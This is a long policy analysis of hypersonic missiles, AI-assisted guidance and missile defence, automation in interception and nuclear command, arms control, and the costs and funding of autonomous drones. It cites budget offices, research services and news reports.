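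Other researchers apply reinforcement learning to the engine. In an "unstart", shock waves disrupt the air entering a hypersonic engine and can reduce its thrust. In *Hypersonic Flow Control*, Mondal and Jagtap (2026) trained a controller that kept the airflow stable across a wide range of pressures. They simulated a two-dimensional intake at Mach 5, the bottom of the hypersonic range.

### Detecting faults and recognising targets

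Software can look for faults by comparing how the missile moves with how it should move, but a weak actuator (the motor that moves a fin) and unexpectedly thin air can have similar effects. Gaudet and Furfaro's team trained a guidance system that coped with simulated actuator faults by correcting the missile's motion without identifying the cause. That may be enough to reach the target, but engineers still need to identify the fault after a failed test.

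Target recognition is the use of AI that matters most for human control. A missile aimed at a building needs only coordinates, but a ship can move while the missile is in flight. The Congressional Budget Office puts the flight time of the planned American missiles at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. In that time, a ship sailing at 30 knots travels 14 to 28 kilometres. The missile must therefore either receive a new position on the way or search for the ship on arrival.

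A hypersonic missile is an autonomous weapon if its software looks for any ship that matches a stored description, rather than the particular ship a commander chose. This difference matters more at hypersonic speed because the operators may have no working radio link to correct a mistake.

### Which missiles are in service

Russia and China had gliders in service years before the United States did.

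| Country | Weapon | Type | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | Avangard | Glider with a nuclear warhead | In service |
| Russia | Zircon | Cruise missile | In use against Ukraine |
| China | DF-17 | Missile that carries a glider | In service |
| United States | Dark Eagle | Army glider with a conventional warhead | First battery in service |
| United States | Conventional Prompt Strike | Navy missile with the same glider | In development |

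The US Army originally planned to deploy Dark Eagle in 2023. In December 2025 the Pentagon's test office said the missile had not yet proved effective in rigorous operational testing, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Army Says It’s On Track to Deploy First US Hypersonic Weapon* (2025). The following March, Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the Army's missile programmes, said the first battery was within a few weeks of having everything it needed (Bloomberg Government's *Army ‘Very Close’ to Fully Fielding First US Hypersonic Missile* (2026)). By the end of November Lozano called it "fully fielded", according to Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General*. That means soldiers have the equipment, but it doesn't resolve the test office's doubts about whether the missile works well enough in combat.

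It is not publicly known whether any of these missiles uses learned guidance. Armed forces keep guidance software secret, so their silence is weak evidence either way. Forces News reports that Dark Eagle's glider manoeuvres actively in flight, but conventional guidance can do that too. There is some evidence about interceptors, since Gaudet writes that most deployed designs of the type in that study use the standard autopilot.

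Press reports of "AI-powered" missiles are hard to interpret because the phrase could mean that engineers used a surrogate model during design, that planners used software to choose a route, or that a neural network controls the fins. The claim remains unverified unless a technical document or test report specifies how the missile uses AI.

### Are gliders faster and harder to see?

Tracy and Wright challenged two common arguments for hypersonic weapons, that they arrive sooner than ballistic missiles and evade early warning. They modelled a glider and a ballistic missile launched by the same type of rocket, using flight data from the HTV-2, an American experimental glider.

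Over intercontinental distances, the glider arrived slightly sooner than a ballistic warhead on the usual high arc, which rises more than 1,000 kilometres above the Earth, but later than one on a "depressed trajectory", a flatter and shorter path. The glider's path is also short, but air drag slows it for most of the flight. Starting at six kilometres per second, it loses half its speed over 6,000 kilometres. Turning slows it further, because it has to use some of its lift to move sideways. Better guidance could improve the choice of turns, but every turn would still slow the glider.

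Ground-based radars detect gliders late, but satellites can give earlier warning by detecting their heat. Tracy and Wright calculated that older American warning satellites could see the glider for the first 19 minutes of such a glide, which cover about three-quarters of its maximum range. Newer satellites could see it for almost the entire glide. By the time it had cooled enough to disappear from the newer satellites' view, it could turn aside by only about 200 kilometres.

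Defenders of the weapons question Tracy and Wright's model. Breaking Defense (2021) asked whether the HTV-2, which last flew in 2011, is a good guide to newer designs, and noted that Tracy and Wright accept that better gliders would change their results significantly. The objection has some force, because at a given speed a glider with twice the lift for the same drag would slow down half as quickly. Tracy and Wright's results also don't cover hypersonic cruise missiles, and their comparison of arrival times starts at 6,000 kilometres, well beyond the range of the DF-17 or Dark Eagle. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army’s Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026) gives Dark Eagle's reported range as 1,725 miles (about 2,800 kilometres).

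Tracy and Wright also argue that the Pentagon's interest in budgets and in matching its rivals helped spread mistaken beliefs about the weapons. This claim is harder to test than their physics, and their results on speed and heat don't depend on it.

### What the speed costs

The Congressional Budget Office compared the planned American hypersonic missiles with a close alternative, ballistic missiles whose warheads can manoeuvre near the target. It estimated that buying 300 hypersonic missiles and maintaining them for 20 years would cost $17.9 billion in 2023 dollars (about $60 million per missile), against $13.4 billion (about $45 million per missile) for 300 ballistic missiles of the same range. These figures exclude the cost overruns common in difficult programmes.

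Hypersonic and ballistic missiles could both strike quickly from outside the reach of Chinese or Russian defences. The budget office concluded that hypersonic missiles would probably not survive better than ballistic ones unless the enemy had very effective defences that could intercept missiles in space, which no potential adversary of the United States had deployed by 2023. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Faces Wins, Losses With Hypersonic Weapons* overstates this finding by reporting that hypersonic missiles would survive less well. It also quotes the office's conclusion that the weapons would provide a "niche capability", mainly against targets that are both well defended and extremely urgent. For less urgent targets, slower cruise missiles are cheaper.

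The case for buying hypersonic gliders depends partly on whether China or Russia will deploy good defences that can intercept missiles in space. If either does, gliders will become more valuable because they fly below those defences, and a programme that starts only then would be late. Otherwise, the extra third in cost brings little benefit.

AI could lower the cost if surrogate models let engineers discard bad designs earlier. But the budget office considers heat the main remaining problem and says that understanding it requires extensive flight testing. Surrogate models also need data from those tests.

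### Use in Ukraine

Russia has fired Kinzhal missiles at Ukraine since 2022 and calls them hypersonic. Many analysts do not count the Kinzhal as a hypersonic weapon in the strict sense because it is a ballistic missile launched from an aircraft. The Zircon, which has an engine and flies within the atmosphere, is a better example.

On 7 November 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported a Russian attack with ballistic missiles, Zircons and 172 drones. Air defences stopped four missiles and 149 drones (*4 ракеты обезвредили во время массированной атаки рф баллистикой с "Цирконами"*). Five days later Russia attacked again with Zircons, ballistic missiles and 123 drones, and Ukraine stopped 94 of the drones (UNN, *рф атаковала Украину баллистикой и "Цирконами", обезврежены 94 из 123 дронов*).

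Because Russia fires these weapons together, it is hard to tell how much of the damage is due to hypersonic flight. Ukraine's most serious gap in October was in defense against ballistic missiles, according to *Ukraine's sky has two kinds of threats now* (Zoria, 2026). This fits the budget office's view that ballistic missiles are already difficult to stop. A country without enough suitable interceptors is vulnerable to both ballistic and hypersonic missiles, so an attacker gains less from paying extra for a glider or a scramjet.

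## Do hypersonic weapons leave people time to decide?

Hypersonic weapons leave people a few minutes to decide, if the sensors work. A radar near the target can detect a glider about seven minutes before it arrives. An officer has enough time to approve an interception, but not to consider each missile separately if many arrive together. Air defences have had automatic firing modes for decades, and in 2003 American Patriot batteries killed three friendly airmen. The argument that speed requires automation is much weaker for nuclear retaliation, because a country whose forces can survive an attack does not have to respond before the missiles land.

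### Working out the warning time

A radar on the ground can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Allowing for the slight bending of radio waves, this happens at a distance of about 4.12 × √*h* kilometres, where *h* is the missile's height in metres. For a glider at a height of 40 kilometres, the distance is 4.12 × 200, or about 820 kilometres. At two kilometres per second, the glider covers this in 410 seconds, just under seven minutes.

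*Hypersonic Aircraft* has a similar calculation for Russia's Zircon. The table adds a slow cruise missile and a ballistic warhead on a 10,000-kilometre flight, with the radar at the target in each case.

| Missile | Height when first visible | Distance | Time left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subsonic cruise missile | 50 metres | 29 km | 2 minutes |
| Zircon | 20 km | 582 km | 3.5 minutes |
| Glider at 2 km per second | 40 km | 820 km | 7 minutes |
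| Long-range ballistic warhead | About 1,200 km | About 3,600 km | 11 minutes |

The radar can detect the ballistic warhead more than four times as far away as the glider, but the warhead is so much faster that the defender gains only about four minutes. The slowest missile gives the least warning, so flying low reduces the warning time of a defender who relies on ground radar more than flying fast does.

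These times are upper limits, since hills block the view and a radar may be too weak to detect a small object at the horizon. A second radar 1,000 kilometres closer to the attacker would add about eight minutes, but a glider can fly around it.

Satellites add warning time by detecting the rocket's heat soon after launch. A glider travelling 2,000 kilometres at an average of two kilometres per second takes about 17 minutes to arrive, so a satellite that needs a minute or two to raise the alarm roughly doubles the warning. But the extra minutes are less useful than the last seven minutes, because the launch doesn't reveal the glider's path. Leaders would know an attack had begun, but might not know which country or city was the target.

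### From detection to interception

The defence has to track a glider for its whole flight to shoot at it. The older American warning satellites are in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. Former Pentagon research chief Mike Griffin has said hypersonic targets are 10 to 20 times dimmer than what those satellites normally track, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2025). A satellite at 1,000 kilometres receives about 1,300 times as much of the target's heat as one in geostationary orbit, because the signal weakens with the square of the distance. But it sees much less of the Earth and soon moves on, so the defence needs many satellites that hand the target from one to the next.

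The American design uses two kinds of satellite to track missiles. Satellites with a wide field of view find the missile and direct a more sensitive type, the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor (HBTSS), towards it. HBTSS covers a smaller area but is meant to measure the missile's position accurately enough to guide an interceptor. Image-recognition software could help by distinguishing missiles from fires and sunlit clouds.

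Next, the system has to work out which detections belong to the same object. If two sensors each see ten objects, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair them up. Software can find a good match without trying them all, but decoys and small differences between the sensors' clocks make mistakes more likely. Delays also matter, because a glider moves two kilometres for every second a message takes to arrive.

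Then the software has to predict where the glider will be when the interceptor arrives. If the glider can turn with a sideways acceleration equal to gravity, it could be 18 kilometres to either side of its old course after one minute and about 70 after two. Doubling the delay roughly quadruples the error, so faster data processing can help as much as a faster interceptor. A neural network might learn which turns are likely, but defenders have seen few enemy gliders in flight, so they would have to train it mostly on simulations. The enemy could choose a turn that the simulations left out.

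Finally, software assigns interceptors to targets, much as a drone swarm divides up tasks, and the battery fires. Established mathematical methods can do all of this without machine learning. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service doubt that current American command systems could process the data quickly enough.

General Michael Guetlein runs Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. At a hearing in April 2026, he said AI would make sense of more data and so produce "a better fire control solution", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026). Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* likewise reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in command and control. These statements describe plans, and at the same hearing Lieutenant General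 Heath Collins, head of the Missile Defense Agency, listed AI and machine learning among the areas where his agency might be short of expertise.

### What the United States has built

Marc Berkowitz, an assistant secretary of defense, told senators that the American homeland had "no defense against hypersonic weapons". Sensors are further along in development than interceptors.

*Missile Defense Agency satellites track first hypersonic launch* (Albon, 2024) reports that HBTSS satellites followed a hypersonic test flight for the first time in June 2024. In March 2025 the Navy used their data in a simulated engagement of a manoeuvring target. This tested the sensors and the links, but not an interceptor's ability to hit the target.

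Launches for the wider tracking and data network resumed in July 2026 after a pause (Scully, 2026, *SpaceX Rocket Delivers Satellites for Military’s New Missile Warning/Tracking System*). The July launch brought the number of data-relay satellites in orbit to 63, half the planned number, but the laser links meant to connect them were still unproven (Space Daily, 2026, *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites*). A few days later, the Space Development Agency ordered another 36 missile-tracking satellites for up to $1.75 billion (Dinner, 2026, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*). If the laser links don't work well, a satellite that detects a glider may not be able to pass on the glider's position in time.

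The main interceptor is the Glide Phase Interceptor, which Northrop Grumman is developing in a joint programme with Japan. It is meant to hit gliders in the long middle part of their flight. Congress ordered a first working version by the end of 2029 and a complete one by the end of 2032. Funding cuts then delayed it by about three years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Boosts Funds for Hypersonic Interceptor to $1.3 Billion* (2026), and the Pentagon added $475 million in April 2026 to speed it up. Earlier reports suggested it might not arrive until 2035.

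Golden Dome is supposed to connect all this. The Pentagon wants a first version by summer 2028 and the whole system by 2035. The first large tests checked software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, said in November that the command system had "passed with flying colors", but notes that the Pentagon has released few details.

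The 2028 version of Golden Dome will mostly connect existing equipment, so it may provide better information about an approaching glider but lack a missile designed to stop it. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027 (Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026)).

Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20. The two estimates also cover different systems. The Pentagon would not share its design, so the budget office priced a shield against every threat in President Trump's 2025 order, whereas Guetlein now gives priority to attacks by "rogue" states and attacks meant to kill the country's leaders. Even the system the budget office priced would probably fail to stop an all-out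 attack, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026).

### Patriot against the Kinzhal

The best combat evidence comes from Ukraine, where American-made Patriot batteries have shot down Russian Kinzhals since May 2023. Ukraine said it destroyed six in one night that month. In August 2024 its commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said it had shot down 28 of the 111 Kinzhals Russia had fired, or about 25%.

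This figure understates Patriot's success rate against missiles within its range, because Ukraine has few batteries, each protects a small area, and many Kinzhals flew outside their range. If half of the 111 Kinzhals came within range of a battery, the batteries stopped about half of those.

Interception rates can also change quickly. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Ukraine's rate for ballistic missiles had fallen from 37% in August to 6% in September, apparently because Russia had changed how its Iskanders and Kinzhals manoeuvre just before impact. A shortage of interceptors or a different choice of targets could also lower the rate, but the drop suggests that software that predicts a missile's path from its past behaviour may become unreliable when that behaviour changes.

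This evidence shows that a defence can hit a very fast missile as it dives at a target near the battery, but because the Kinzhal is ballistic, we can't infer how well a defence would work against a glider that manoeuvres over thousands of kilometres.

### Does speed force machines to decide?

In the earlier example, a radar first detects the glider 820 kilometres away. Suppose the crew needs 30 seconds to confirm the track and wants to hit the glider 200 kilometres from its target, with an interceptor that averages two kilometres per second. The interceptor flies for 100 seconds, so the crew must launch it before the glider comes within 400 kilometres, which leaves 180 seconds to decide.

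Three minutes is a short but workable time to decide about one missile. If 20 arrive together, the crew has nine seconds for each. The number of missiles therefore does more than their speed to exclude people from the decision, as it would in a large attack with ordinary ballistic missiles. A satellite warning gives the crew more time to prepare. They can launch a shorter-range interceptor later, which gives them more time to decide but less chance of a second shot.

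Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, consider the much harder case of a national shield that must sort thousands of objects. They support Golden Dome, and conclude that there would be "no time for a human decision on each shot". They also quote Guetlein, who said in September that Golden Dome's command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as a threat accelerates.

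They are probably right about individual shots, but officers could still approve a plan for all 20 missiles in three minutes, or decide before an attack which kinds of object the system may shoot at, in which area and for how long. People would still make a decision, but it would be more general, and they would make it before they knew exactly what was coming. Guetlein's approach also requires a decision about when peacetime rules end. If software makes that decision, the promise of human control in peacetime is a much weaker safeguard.

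Interceptors in space would shorten the time further, because some are meant to hit a rocket while its engine is still burning, which usually lasts three to five minutes. At that point, defenders may not know where the rocket is going or whether it carries a weapon or a satellite. A wrong decision could destroy another country's space launch over that country's own territory. This is a stronger reason to worry about automatic interception than hypersonic speed is.

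### Automatic air defence and its accidents

Patriot can fire in an automatic mode, like the Phalanx guns on warships. Crews use such modes because an incoming missile may leave them only seconds to respond. Hypersonic speed also makes automation safer in one respect. A fast missile is easier to recognize than most targets on the ground, since no airliner flies at two kilometres per second at a height of 40 kilometres.

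In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. British investigators found that the software had classified the descending aircraft as a missile aimed at radars. The battery received no valid identification signal from the aircraft. The battery's crew controlled the decision to fire, but they had about a minute to make it and little information besides the software's wrong classification.

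On 2 April another battery killed Nathan White, the pilot of an American F/A-18, after its system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who has written on autonomous weapons, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as it was ready. Ballistic missiles look nothing like aircraft, but this difference did not prevent the error because the track itself was false.

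The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties in that campaign, while Iraq had launched nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. Automatic fire is therefore much safer where friendly aircraft are rare. The board recommended more operator control and better identification.

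### Interception and retaliation

An interceptor is useless once the missile has landed, so defenders who wait for certainty may lose their only chance to stop it. Retaliation has no such deadline if enough weapons survive. A country with nuclear submarines at sea can wait for an explosion, find out who caused it and respond hours or days later.

Mistakenly firing an interceptor also has very different consequences from mistakenly launching a nuclear strike. An interceptor fired at a false target may hit nothing, although interceptors killed friendly airmen in 2003. A nuclear strike in response to a false alarm would start the kind of war that nuclear weapons are meant to deter.

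Leaders feel pressure to act early because they fear an attack could destroy their missiles in the silos or kill the people who can order their use. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and detecting it, assessing the attack and transmitting orders may leave a president less than ten minutes to decide. Hypersonic gliders can add to the pressure even when they arrive no sooner than ballistic missiles, because leaders may not know until late whether the target is an airfield or the capital. Radar also cannot show whether a glider carries a nuclear warhead. The Congressional Research Service warns that such weapons could give each side a reason to strike first in a crisis, even if neither had planned to.

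In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear strategy, argued that new weapons, including hypersonic ones, were leaving a president too little time to decide. They said the United States should consider an AI system that could detect an attack and direct a response people had chosen beforehand. The Soviet Union had built a partial precedent, called Perimeter. By most accounts, it checked for nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the leadership, then passed the authority to launch to officers in a bunker, who still had to act.

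Lowther and McGiffin identified a real problem, but automatic retaliation is a poor solution. Submarines, more reliable communications and a clear line of succession can protect a country's ability to retaliate without requiring it to believe a warning within minutes. An automatic system would also have to avoid error for as long as it was switched on. If the chance of a false launch were 1% a year, the chance of at least one over 50 years would be about 40%.

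### False alarms and promises of human control

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the error.

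The United States also had false alarms. In 1979 a training scenario appeared on live warning screens as a large Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings. Staff checked the warnings against data from other sensors and found no sign of an attack.

Software can make such comparisons too, and designers could easily program it to wait for radar confirmation. But Petrov also asked whether the reported attack made sense, which was useful because nobody had foreseen that kind of fault. Another officer might have chosen differently, and a warning system that has been right for years may make the next officer less sceptical, through the automation bias seen in other military systems.

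The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first joint statement of this kind by American and Chinese leaders, but it is narrower than the 2022 pledge because it doesn't mention the information behind the decision. Under the 2024 statement, a president with five minutes to respond to an AI assessment that an attack is under way would still formally be in control.

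Neither statement is binding or provides for inspections, and Russia did not join them. In December 2024 the US Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for people to take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. But governments that accept the general principle have been much less willing to let others define it. A year later the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

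### Why no treaty limits hypersonic weapons

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads but covered only a few hypersonic weapons. Russia's Avangard counted because it was carried by the SS-19, a missile already under the treaty. Shorter-range weapons such as the Kinzhal, Zircon and Dark Eagle did not count, and China was not a party. The treaty also defined a ballistic missile as one that follows a ballistic path for most of its flight, so a country could argue that a new missile type built only to carry gliders was exempt. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

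A year earlier, the Congressional Research Service had asked Congress to consider whether the United States should expand New START, negotiate a new agreement or begin with transparency measures. Transparency measures would be the easiest to agree on, since advance notice of tests and separate bases for nuclear and conventional gliders could reduce the risk of a mistake without limiting either side's arsenal.

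Export controls address the spread of missiles, not the time leaders have to respond to them. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, have agreed to export missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres only rarely. The regime is voluntary, does not include China, and does not limit what a country builds for itself. In 2017 researchers at the RAND Corporation proposed that the United States, Russia and China agree not to export complete hypersonic missiles or their main components. This would suit all three by protecting their lead, but other countries might resent it for the same reason.

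In 2015, Mark Gubrud, an American physicist and arms-control advocate, proposed a ban on flight tests of hypersonic weapons. A ban would have been fairly easy to monitor, because engineers need flight tests as well as simulations to solve the heating problem, and satellites can detect the launches and the hot gliders. It would have worked best before anyone had a reliable weapon. Today it would favour countries that have finished testing, and the countries in the agreement would have to distinguish banned gliders from spacecraft returning to Earth and ballistic warheads that manoeuvre near the target.

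Missile defence is the deeper obstacle to limiting hypersonic weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that countries may refuse such limits unless missile and air defences are limited too. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin described Russia's gliders as a response to the United States' 2002 withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Some analysts see a similar motive in China, which wants to be sure it could retaliate after an American first strike.

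American officials reject that trade. Berkowitz told the senators in April that Russia and China build missile defences themselves and object to American ones mainly to keep the United States vulnerable to threats. Senator Angus King asked why deterrence would not work against China when it had worked against the Soviet Union without a shield. If King is right, the United States could give up part of Golden Dome in exchange for limits on gliders and lose little. The Pentagon instead plans to finish the shield by 2035, which gives Russia and China another reason to keep the weapons most likely to get past it.

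## What is the military case for autonomy, and does it hold?

The military case is strong for software that guides a drone to a target a person chose (terminal guidance), and for automatic defence against missiles. It is weaker for attack drones that choose their own targets, because terminal guidance and fibre-optic cables provide many of the same benefits. A cheap guidance module can pay for itself even if it raises the hit rate only slightly. Building large numbers of drones depends on factories and parts as well as AI, and the American Replicator programme delivered hundreds by August 2025 instead of the thousands it had promised. Wargames suggest that automated forces could escalate a crisis by accident, but they can't show how likely this is.

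### Jamming and scarce soldiers

Kateryna Bondar, who studies Ukraine's drones, said at an event transcribed in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025) that the main function of AI in these drones is to overcome jamming and false navigation signals. Bondar also gave the best reply to this case for autonomy, which is that AI is hard to develop and Ukrainian engineers found a simpler answer to jamming, the fibre-optic cable. Manufacturers claim ranges of 40 to 50 kilometres, and the pilot gets a better picture than by radio. But the reel is heavy, so the drone can carry less explosive.

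An autonomous weapon has the clearest advantage against a mobile missile launcher about 200 kilometres behind the front. A control cable can't reach that far, and stored coordinates soon go out of date because the launcher moves. But heavier civilian traffic there makes false alarms more common.

The second argument is that machines can replace soldiers. Bondar's earlier study for CSIS found broad agreement among Ukrainian officers and manufacturers that uncrewed systems should take over direct combat. It calls this "an existential necessity" because Russia has many more people to draw on. Machines also don't get tired or frightened.

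Much of this benefit comes from remote control. A soldier who steers a robot from a shelter is already much safer than one who walks beside it. Bondar said Ukraine's most useful ground robots carry supplies to the trenches and bring back the wounded. Others, at about $2,000 each, carry a mine into an enemy trench and explode. Robots with guns are the least useful, since aiming from a moving vehicle on rough ground is hard.

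Autonomy can also reduce the number of operators. With terminal guidance, a typical pilot may hit several times as many targets in the same number of flights while still choosing every target. Letting the software choose targets would save more labour, because one person could launch many drones at once. People would still have to plan the missions and repair and transport the drones, and the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) lists the staff needed to operate thousands of drones as an open question for Congress.

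### Speed, precision and rivals

Guetlein, the head of Golden Dome, argues convincingly for automating missile defence as an attack speeds up, because a crew may have only seconds to deal with each missile.

Air combat may be another case. In a 2020 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, software from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The software received perfect information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft would not have. In 2023, DARPA and the US Air Force let AI fly a modified F-16 in close manoeuvres against a crewed one, with safety pilots on board. The Air Force now wants 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters, by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026).

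Speed is a weaker argument for autonomy in most attacks on ground targets. Suppose it takes ten minutes to find and identify a vehicle, 20 seconds to approve the strike and eight minutes for the drone to arrive. Removing the approval would shorten the process by about 2%. Faster searching or a drone that is already overhead would save much more time, and neither requires software to make the final choice.

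The best-known argument about precision comes from the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that a robot could hold its fire longer than a soldier because it doesn't need to protect itself, and that it would not kill out of fear or anger. He has also supported a moratorium until robots can do better than people.

Current drones don't meet that standard. Accurate steering doesn't help civilians if the software has picked the wrong vehicle. The argument would be stronger with evidence that software identifies targets better than people under the same conditions, but no trial comparing the two in combat is public.

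The last argument is that a country can't risk falling behind. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the former deputy defense secretary Robert Work, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons partly because it did not trust Russia or China to comply. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said Replicator would help overcome China's "advantage in mass: more ships, more missiles, more forces".

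A government that gives up a useful weapon while others keep it takes a risk. But the best answer to an enemy's drones may be good defences rather than similar drones. If every country builds the weapon to avoid that risk, all of them spend more and may end up no safer. The argument therefore supports both building the weapons and seeking an agreement to limit them, provided each side can check what the other is doing.

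### What it costs to hit a target

The Congressional Research Service says Replicator was meant to make an enemy spend more on stopping a drone than the drone costs. Current prices make this approach attractive.

| Weapon | Approximate price |
| --- | --- |
| Ukrainian FPV drone | $200–1,000 |
| Small drone for the US Army | $2,900 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | A few thousand dollars |
| Russian Shahed-type attack drone | $20,000–70,000 |
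| American Patriot PAC-3 MSE missile | $4.3 million |

The FPV and Shahed prices come from the CSIS event. The US Army figure divides a $1 billion programme by its roughly 340,000 planned drones, as described by Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. The Patriot figure divides $6.1 billion by the 1,429 missiles it would buy under the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). (The Department of Defense has used this second name since 2025.)

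The average cost of a hit is the drone's price divided by its chance of hitting. A $500 FPV drone that hits 15% of the time costs about $3,300 per hit. Adding a $100 guidance module that raises the hit rate to 75% would cut that to $800. The 75% may be much too high, but the module would pay for itself if it raised the rate from 15% to just 18%. For an expert pilot who already hits 40% of the time, the module would have to raise the rate to 48% to break even. The financial case for terminal guidance is therefore good even if its makers exaggerate how well it works.

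The same calculation works for defence. The table below shows the cost of stopping one Shahed, with assumed success rates and an assumed price of $3,000 for an interceptor drone.

| Defence | Chance of success | Average cost per Shahed stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot missile | 90% | $4.7 million |
| Interceptor drone | 60% | $5,000 |
| Interceptor drone | 30% | $10,000 |
| Interceptor drone | 5% | $60,000 |

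If a Shahed costs $35,000, shooting it down with interceptor drones costs less than the Shahed itself as long as more than about 9% of interceptors succeed. Russia's jet-powered drones threaten this advantage because they may be too fast for the interceptors to catch. The table also excludes the costs of crews, radars and failed launches that leave no time for a second attempt.

A Patriot missile can still be worth firing at a cheap drone. If the drone has a 50% chance of destroying its target and the missile has a 90% chance of stopping the drone, the shot saves money whenever the target is worth more than about $9.5 million. The larger problem is supply. The budget document requests 1,636 of these missiles for the US Army and Navy. If Russia launched 6,500 jet drones in a month, as Ukraine's prime minister feared, firing one missile at each would use up the order in just over a week.

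The attacker's costs also depend on the defence. In the Russian attack of 7 November 2026, 23 of 172 drones got through, and on 12 November, 29 of 123 did. At $35,000 per drone launched, each drone that got through cost Russia about $260,000 in the first attack and $150,000 in the second. These figures are rough because such raids can include cheaper decoys and more expensive jet drones. When a defence already stops most drones, a small change in its success rate has a large effect on the attacker's cost per drone that gets through.

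### From Replicator to a $54.6 billion request

Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023, aiming to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years. The Pentagon chose several aircraft, including the Switchblade 600 and Altius-600, and hired seven companies to write software to control and coordinate the systems. It secured $200 million for 2024, asked to move another $300 million from other programmes, and requested $500 million for 2025.

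By the deadline, the military had received only hundreds, according to officials cited by DefenseScoop (2025). Officials quoted by MeriTalk considered this major progress and said thousands more were on contract. Delivery was fast for the Pentagon but fell far short of the goal.

It is hard to tell whether the drones suit a war in the Pacific. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, while an ordinary FPV drone flies 5 to 15 kilometres. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) examined whether the chosen systems met the needs of American forces in the region, but it is classified and has no public version.

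The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) has since absorbed Replicator. Its budget was $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a separate spending bill by simple majority.

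The official breakdown of the $53.6 billion shows that most of it is for things other than autonomy.

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Buying uncrewed systems and encouraging production | 16.9 |
| Defence against enemy drones | 14.4 |
| Moving and supplying the systems | 13.5 |
| Software that lets systems work together | 4.5 |
| Training, staff and exercises | 4.3 |

The software would get about 8% of the money. The Pentagon would spend three times as much on stopping other people's drones.

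Congress probably won't provide close to the full amount. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion in October. In November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion reconciliation bill that was supposed to contain the money was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summarises a bill with $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG. That $3 billion is about 13 times DAWG's 2026 budget, but it was only a committee proposal.

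The senators object to the funding method as well as the amount. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that one-time payments won't persuade companies to expand their factories. It also notes that the military had committed only half the money from an earlier reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it.

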